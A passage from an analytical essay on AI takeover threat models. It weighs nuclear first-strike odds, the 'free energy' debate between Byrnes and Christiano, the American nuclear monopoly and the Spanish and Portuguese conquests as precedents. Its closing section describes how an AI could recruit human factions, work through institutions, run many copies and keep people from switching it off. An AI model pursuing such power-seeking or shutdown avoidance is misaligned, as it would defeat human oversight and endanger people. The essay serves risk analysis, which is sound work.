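| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

An attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each of 200 launchers still has an 87% chance of missing at least one. A single surviving submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy dozens of cities. The table treats each launcher separately, so it doesn't cover an attack on something they all depend on, such as the communications leaders use to give orders.

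Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani consider these possibilities in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025). AI could help an attacker find submarines and mobile missiles, interfere with communications, or shoot down missiles in flight. They doubt that it would soon make a disarming attack safe, because the attacker would need almost perfect results against opponents who can adapt. The ocean also remains hard to search. A better algorithm can extract more from a faint signal, but someone still has to build and place the sensors.

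The defender can add launchers, use decoys, and keep its command systems separate from networks that an attacker might enter. More dangerously, a government that fears losing its arsenal might let officers fire without waiting for orders, or it might attack while it still can. Mitre and Predd list instability as a separate problem, and it could arise even if the feared weapon never worked. A failed attempt to gain control could therefore be most destructive in the domain where control is hardest to gain.

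### Byrnes and "free energy"

Each domain has a bottleneck, but Byrnes thinks that a sufficiently sudden jump would get around these bottlenecks by exposing many opportunities at once. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he calls opportunities to gain power that nobody has yet taken "free energy", a term he traces to Yudkowsky and Christiano. Examples include profitable investments that everyone has missed, computer chips that nobody has secured or hacked, and people whom nobody has manipulated or taught to resist manipulation.

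The amount of free energy depends on the abilities of whoever is trying to exploit it. A market may offer no profitable trades to a human trader but many to a much more capable AI. Opportunities can therefore increase suddenly even though the world itself hasn't changed.

Christiano's answer is to use up these opportunities early. If many people have weaker but well-behaved AI systems, those systems will make the profitable investments, secure the chips and fix the software flaws, so a more powerful AI that appears later will find less to exploit. Project Glasswing is a small version of this approach, since its partners used Mythos Preview to find flaws before hostile users had anything comparable.

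Byrnes doubts that this can work if AI goes from nearly useless to vastly superhuman within two years. Even if moderately capable systems spread around the world for five years first, a much more capable one could later outbid or overpower them all. He gives the same answer for three or five steps to superintelligence, because at least one step would be large enough to open up enormous opportunities that earlier systems couldn't exploit.

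Arithmetic supports part of this argument. If n steps cover the whole distance, the largest must cover at least 1/n of it, which is a fifth for five steps but only a hundredth for a hundred. The argument therefore depends on Byrnes's expectation that there will be only a few steps. He also has to assume that a fifth of the distance is enough for a takeover, and nobody knows how to measure the distance or how much of it a takeover requires.

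He also expects early gains to help an AI make later ones. The first AI to take over some chips can use them to go after more, or to hold back its competitors. He thinks requiring developers to publish their models wouldn't prevent this, because it would speed up the final stage of development and governments couldn't enforce it on small groups with a few chips.

The cyber results of 2026 give each of them some support. Defenders using Mythos Preview found thousands of flaws, as Christiano would hope. But a later model could break into a hardened network where the designers had planted no weakness and GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed. Removing the opportunities that one model can find may therefore leave others for a later model to exploit.

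Spreading weaker AI first also works only if defenders have time to act on what it finds. Suppose a new model exposes F flaws, defenders can fix k of them a month, and hostile users get a similar model T months later. Defenders finish in time only if

k × T ≥ F

Defenders would have to fix almost 1,700 flaws a month to fix 10,000 in six months. The required rate is lower if defenders have a longer head start or the jump between models is smaller. In Byrnes's central scenario, nobody uses the new kind of AI before it is superintelligent, so the head start T is zero and defenders can't work fast enough.

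## Historical cases: the American nuclear monopoly and the Spanish and Portuguese conquests

Two kinds of historical case come up often in arguments about whether an AI system could dominate. Between 1945 and 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, but it didn't take over the world. In the early 1500s, Spanish and Portuguese commanders with roughly a hundred to a thousand men took control of empires and trade routes that far larger forces defended. The conquerors gained much more control than the United States did, even though their technical advantage was much smaller.

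### The chain reaction

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 while crossing a street in London, according to UC San Diego's *Szilard and the Idea of a new bomb*. Suppose a neutron, one of the particles in an atom's nucleus, hits a nucleus and makes it release two neutrons. Those hit two more nuclei, which release four, and the number keeps doubling:

neutrons after n steps = 2^n

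Eighty steps would produce about 10²⁴ neutrons, enough to split roughly half a kilogram of uranium. (In practice some neutrons escape, so the growth is slower.)

Szilard didn't know of any element that would do this. He applied for a British patent in 1934 anyway, and offered it to the government to keep the idea secret. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the War Office turned him down in October 1935, but the Admiralty accepted in February 1936. The patent didn't describe a bomb or even a workable reactor. In his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled testing one last promising element, indium, before giving up. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent.

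That same week in Berlin, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were discovering that uranium breaks in two when it absorbs a neutron, a process now called fission. Szilard heard about it in January 1939 and saw at once that the fragments ought to release more neutrons. He wanted to keep this from Germany, so he decided to warn the two people most likely to think of it, Enrico Fermi and Frédéric Joliot.

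Szilard was too late, because he caught a cold and spent a week or more in bed. By the time he recovered, Fermi had had the same idea and talked about it at a private meeting in Washington. Szilard then borrowed $2,000 from a friend to rent a gram of radium. On 3 March, he and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons in a single afternoon at Columbia University. Joliot's team in France published the same finding on 18 March.

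Szilard still argued for secrecy. He thought that if the Americans stopped publishing, Joliot would eventually have to stop too, because they could read his results and he couldn't read theirs. Fermi disagreed, and the head of the department decided to publish, partly because a colleague wrongly believed that the results had already leaked.

Szilard's idea of a nuclear chain reaction was a real insight, but he had it five years before anyone could use it. It depended on fission, which other people discovered and made public, and three groups then reached the next step within weeks. This is an extreme case of the pattern of independent discovery that Merton described.

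### What the factories added

Turning the idea into a weapon took much longer. Fermi at first gave a chain reaction about a 10% chance. He explained the possibility to a US Navy committee, which did nothing. Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt on 2 August 1939, but Roosevelt didn't receive it until October. The National Park Service dates the official start of the Manhattan Project to 13 August 1942.

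The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, lists what the United States had spent by the end of 1945:

| Part of the project | Cost in 1945 dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, mainly for enriching uranium | $1,188 million | 63% |
| Hanford, for making plutonium | $390 million | 21% |
| Uranium and other special materials | $103 million | 5% |
| Los Alamos, for designing the bomb | $74 million | 4% |
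| Other research and development | $70 million | 4% |
| Government overhead and heavy water | $64 million | 3% |

About 80% of the Manhattan Project's money went to plants that produced uranium and plutonium for bombs, and only 4% to the laboratory at Los Alamos. The total was nearly a million times what Szilard had borrowed for his experiment. About 130,000 people worked on the project, or roughly one American in a thousand. Even so, Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, puts the cost at a little under 1% of American war spending.

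Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the average cost of the first four bombs at $5 billion in 1996 dollars. But nearly three-quarters of the project's money went to construction and equipment, much of which could keep producing material for later bombs.

Wellerstein thinks this is also why Germany was never close to having a bomb. Its scientists made some mistakes but weren't far behind in their understanding. But Germany lacked an industrial programme.

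The insight made a bomb possible for any country with good physicists, but the United States got its lead from its factories. The bomb is therefore a poor example of a single idea putting its owner ahead. An AI breakthrough would resemble the bomb only if it needed the world's largest data centres, rather than the gaming GPU Byrnes expects.

### Four years of monopoly

The United States tested its first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949, just over four years later. The table shows how many bombs the United States had between those tests. The official figures are from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*.

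| Year | Bombs, official figure | Total power, in millions of tons of TNT | Bombs, according to Gartner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |

Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, part of a large collection of American historical statistics, gives higher numbers for every year than the official series, which is probably the better guide. The Department of Defense's *Increasing Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2010) and the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013) both refer readers to the Energy Department's figures for these years. Gartner's series and the official one both start very low and rise quickly after 1947.

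Few people knew how low the numbers were. Senator Brien McMahon, who had written much of the law governing American atomic energy, complained in 1949 that only a handful of officials could say whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) reprints his remarks. The secrecy may have helped the United States, since a rival that overestimated the arsenal would have been more cautious.

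The United States also had limited ability to use the bombs it had. A large team of technicians needed about two days to assemble each early bomb by hand. As late as 1948, only about thirty American bombers could carry an atomic bomb, and they needed bases abroad to reach most Soviet cities.

Spies shortened the American lead, and historians often estimate that they saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. Using the design still took an enormous industrial effort, because the Soviet Union had to find uranium and build its own reactors. In July 1949, weeks before the first Soviet test, the CIA thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953.

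The United States tried to use its lead to secure a permanent system of atomic control. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would control all dangerous atomic work. No country could veto punishment for violations, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy the bombs first. Under Baruch's plan it would have had to stop its own project while the Americans still had their weapons and their knowledge. It refused, and the plan never took effect. A follower that expects to catch up soon has little reason to accept terms that preserve the leader's advantage.

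The monopoly also didn't prevent a direct challenge. In June 1948 the Soviet Union blocked the roads, railways and canals into the western half of Berlin. The United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a signal, but these weren't among the few that could carry atomic bombs. American and British aircraft flew in food and coal for nearly a year, and the bomb may have discouraged Soviet forces from shooting them down. The Soviet Union ended the blockade in May 1949.

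Some people wanted to use the monopoly before it ended. In 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any potential enemy's ability to make atomic weapons before that enemy became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control. President Truman's government never adopted a policy of preventive war.

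### Unwilling or unable

One reading of these years is that the United States could have ruled the world and chose not to. Joshua Fox, a member of Grace's reading group on Bostrom's book, thought it could have succeeded by attacking Soviet cities in the first year and building more bombs while the Soviet Union was off balance. Another member, writing as Lumifer, argued that losing a few more cities wouldn't have crippled the Soviet Union, since it had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. Lumifer added that Stalin might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe.

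The American military's analysis supports Lumifer. In May 1949 a committee under General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities, more than twice as many bombs as the United States had at the end of 1948. The committee estimated that the attack could kill 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%. It didn't expect the Soviet Union to surrender, or its armies to stop advancing into Western Europe.

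American officials also had moral objections. NSC 68, a secret policy paper of April 1950, argued against a surprise attack partly because many Americans would find it repugnant. But it predicted that the Soviet Union would survive the attack and could still dominate most of Europe and Asia. Since officials doubted an attack would work, we can't infer much from their restraint about what they would have done with a weapon that guaranteed victory.

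The advantage in explosives also didn't extend to other kinds of military power. The United States shrank its armed forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947. Atomic bombs could destroy cities but couldn't occupy them, find hidden laboratories or replace a government. An American attempt to control the Soviet Union would have needed millions of soldiers as well as bombs.

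A longer lead might have changed the balance. The official stockpile grew about 3.6-fold a year between 1947 and 1949, and by 1953 the United States had 1,169 bombs with 280 times the total explosive power of the 1947 stockpile. If the CIA's most likely date for the first Soviet bomb had been right, the Soviet Union would have faced about a thousand American bombs with none of its own. The number might have been smaller, though, because the United States built so many partly in response to the actual Soviet test and the Korean War. The United States did not meet the earlier condition U < L, but the time it needed may have exceeded its lead by only a few years.

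An AI system might also accept risks that Truman's government wouldn't. Larks, a member of the reading group, imagined an American attack with a 50% chance of world domination and a 50% chance of destruction. Most governments would refuse such a gamble, but an AI that cared only about its chance of controlling the distant future might take it. However, Grace pointed out that the United States was already a large fraction of the world, and that the few people who built the bomb could hardly have used it to take over by themselves. The American case is therefore closer to a powerful state with an AI breakthrough than to a small company with one.

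### Three conquests by small forces

The Spanish and Portuguese conquests are the most commonly cited counterexample to the claim that a takeover requires enormous resources. Kokotajlo makes this argument in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*.

| Commander | Main period | His own force | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés | 1519 to 1521 | About 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons | Aztec empire, with several million people | Captured the capital, Tenochtitlan |
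| Francisco Pizarro | From 1532 | 168 men | Inca empire, larger than the Aztec empire | Captured the capital, Cuzco, and Spain completed its control by 1572 |
| Afonso de Albuquerque | 1506 to 1513 | Usually about 1,000 men | States around the Indian Ocean | Seized many of the most important ports |

Cortés entered Tenochtitlan as a guest and took the emperor hostage. He then defeated a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him and took its survivors into his own army. In 1520 the Aztecs drove him out of the city with heavy losses. He came back in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, and won.

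Pizarro captured the Inca emperor at a meeting he had promised would be peaceful. He gave orders through his prisoner for months before killing him, and the Spanish then ruled through a puppet, Manco Inca. When Manco Inca rebelled, he destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements but couldn't retake Cuzco.

Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso owed their advantage to several things rather than a single idea. They had better ships, steel, horses and guns, though Afonso's enemies sometimes had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo thinks technology was essential but not sufficient. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them and left. He thinks the conquerors were also more skilled in strategy and diplomacy because they had more experience of such encounters. The Portuguese had spent about a century seizing ports and building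 forts along the African coast, and Pizarro could learn from Cortés.

Kokotajlo may underestimate the Spaniards' technology, since neither the Aztecs nor the Incas had steel weapons, horses or guns. In *Predictions/questions about conquistadors?*, which he wrote before reading any full-length histories, he ranked steel armour first in importance, then horses, steel weapons and guns, but gave that exact order only a 20% chance of being right. He later read that many Spaniards had exchanged their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good.

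His main target is the belief that a conqueror must be stronger than everyone else combined. In Kokotajlo's talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he calls military takeover "a diplomatic process" of getting people to obey. A conqueror can start small because each victory brings allies for the next fight. If an army doubles after every victory, then

size after n victories = starting size × 2^n

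and 500 men become 128,000 after eight victories.

This also changes the odds. The earlier figure of 0.1% for beating ten opponents at even odds assumed that the fights were independent. If the attacker instead fights them one at a time, and each victory halves the chance of losing the next fight, the chance of winning all ten is 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.875 and so on, or about 29%. These numbers are only an illustration. Nearly all the risk is in the first few fights, which fits how close Cortés and Pizarro both came to failing early on.

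### Allies, disease and luck

The most common objection is that a few hundred Spaniards didn't really conquer anybody. At the final battle for Tenochtitlan, about 99% of Cortés's army was local. A commenter on Kokotajlo's talk cited the historian Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, which describes many rival peoples looking for allies against each other, and especially against the strongest local power. The people of the city of Tlaxcala, who fought beside Cortés, saw the Spaniards as useful allies in their own war against the Aztecs.

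Kokotajlo replied that an AI could recruit allies too. In Grace's reading group, he wrote that an AI takeover might look like a third world war between human factions, in which the AI acts as strategic adviser to one of them and is somehow in charge when the war ends.

This is a good answer to the claim that a small force can't even begin a conquest. It doesn't explain how Spain came to rule Mexico, which Tlaxcala hadn't intended. Kokotajlo first wrote that the Spanish broke their treaties with their allies, but later said he wasn't sure this was true. The same commenter pointed out that Tlaxcala kept a favoured status after the conquest. At first the Spanish left most local rulers in place and used the existing systems of tribute and forced labour, and they took a very long time to establish direct control. An AI adviser might gain power in the same gradual way, if the people who relied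 on it became less able to govern without it.

Disease is a harder objection. Smallpox and other European diseases killed a huge share of the people of the Americas, who had no immunity to them. After readers raised this, Kokotajlo added a caveat limiting his conclusion to times of chaos and disruption, but he withdrew the caveat after reading three histories. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, he argued that smallpox arrived in Mexico only with the force that came to arrest Cortés. The disease also killed Cortés's allies, and Cortés still had to fight a large army to take the city. Afonso had no help from disease.

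These points are fairly convincing for Mexico and the Indian Ocean, but less so for Peru, where the caveat that Kokotajlo withdrew still seems right. By his account, Pizarro arrived during a civil war and a devastating plague. Superior numbers are of little use if the people who would organise a defence are dead or fighting each other, so it matters less that the empire would have vastly outnumbered 168 Spaniards even if it had lost nine-tenths of its people.

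Kokotajlo argues that he didn't just pick three lucky men, since all three came from the same small region within a few decades, and Cortés and Pizarro attacked the two largest empires in the Americas. Before he had heard of Afonso, he also predicted that he would find a third case. In his talk, he acknowledged that six to twelve other expeditions wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. Those expeditions never fought a large empire, so they aren't direct evidence about the chance of conquering one.

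Two successes in two attempts are still weak evidence. The calculation that gave 88% for GPT-6 Astra's 23 successful runs gives only 22% here. The two conquests also weren't independent, since Pizarro could copy Cortés. Afonso's record is more mixed than Kokotajlo suggests. In 1513 he failed to take Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, so Portugal never fully closed the old trade route.

The surviving accounts may also exaggerate how clever the conquerors were. In *The Aztec Empire*, Gardiner notes that the Spaniards wrote extensively about their exploits and presented the conquest as a just war against childlike people. The story that the Aztecs took the Spaniards for gods comes from a writer in Spain who interviewed returning conquistadors decades later. If the conquerors exaggerated their diplomatic skill, then more of their success must have been due to technology, local politics and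 luck.

### What carries over to AI

An AI system could use several of the conquerors' methods. It could look for groups that already want to bring down the strongest power, offer them help, and work through existing institutions instead of replacing them. It could also exploit its opponents' inexperience, since no government has dealt with an AI system trying to gain power, just as the Aztec and Inca rulers had never dealt with Europeans.

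An AI system could run as many copies of itself as it had chips for, each with the same skills. No conqueror had this advantage. Cortés's reinforcements had to cross an ocean, and he had to trust officers who might betray him. But an AI's rivals could benefit from copying too. AI developers have often matched each other's systems within months, whereas the Aztecs couldn't breed horses or make steel in time to save their capital. Someone who stole an AI model would also have far less to build than the Soviet Union did after stealing the design of the bomb.

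Speed would help an AI less with work that depended on human allies than with work it could do through computers. Defenders also learn of attacks faster now. As far as anyone knows, the Inca emperor had heard nothing about how Cortés captured the Aztec emperor more than ten years earlier, whereas governments today would learn of a similar attack within hours.

Japan is an example of a weaker country that had time to respond. American warships forced it to open its ports in the 1850s, when its weapons were far behind those of the Western powers. No foreign power conquered Japan while it bought and copied Western technology, and by 1905 it had defeated Russia in a war.

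An AI system would depend more on its opponents than the conquerors did. Cortés's men could eat local food and fight with swords they already owned. An AI needs electricity, data centres and replacement chips, and at first people would control nearly all of these. They could switch it off if they noticed the danger in time and agreed on what to do. The AI would therefore need allies who could protect its hardware, or a way to make switching it off too damaging to its opponents.

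The American nuclear monopoly differs from a breakthrough in broadly capable AI because a bomb can't govern a defeated country and such an AI might. An AI superior only in cyberattacks or weapons design would leave its owner with the same shortage of people that the United States faced in 1946.
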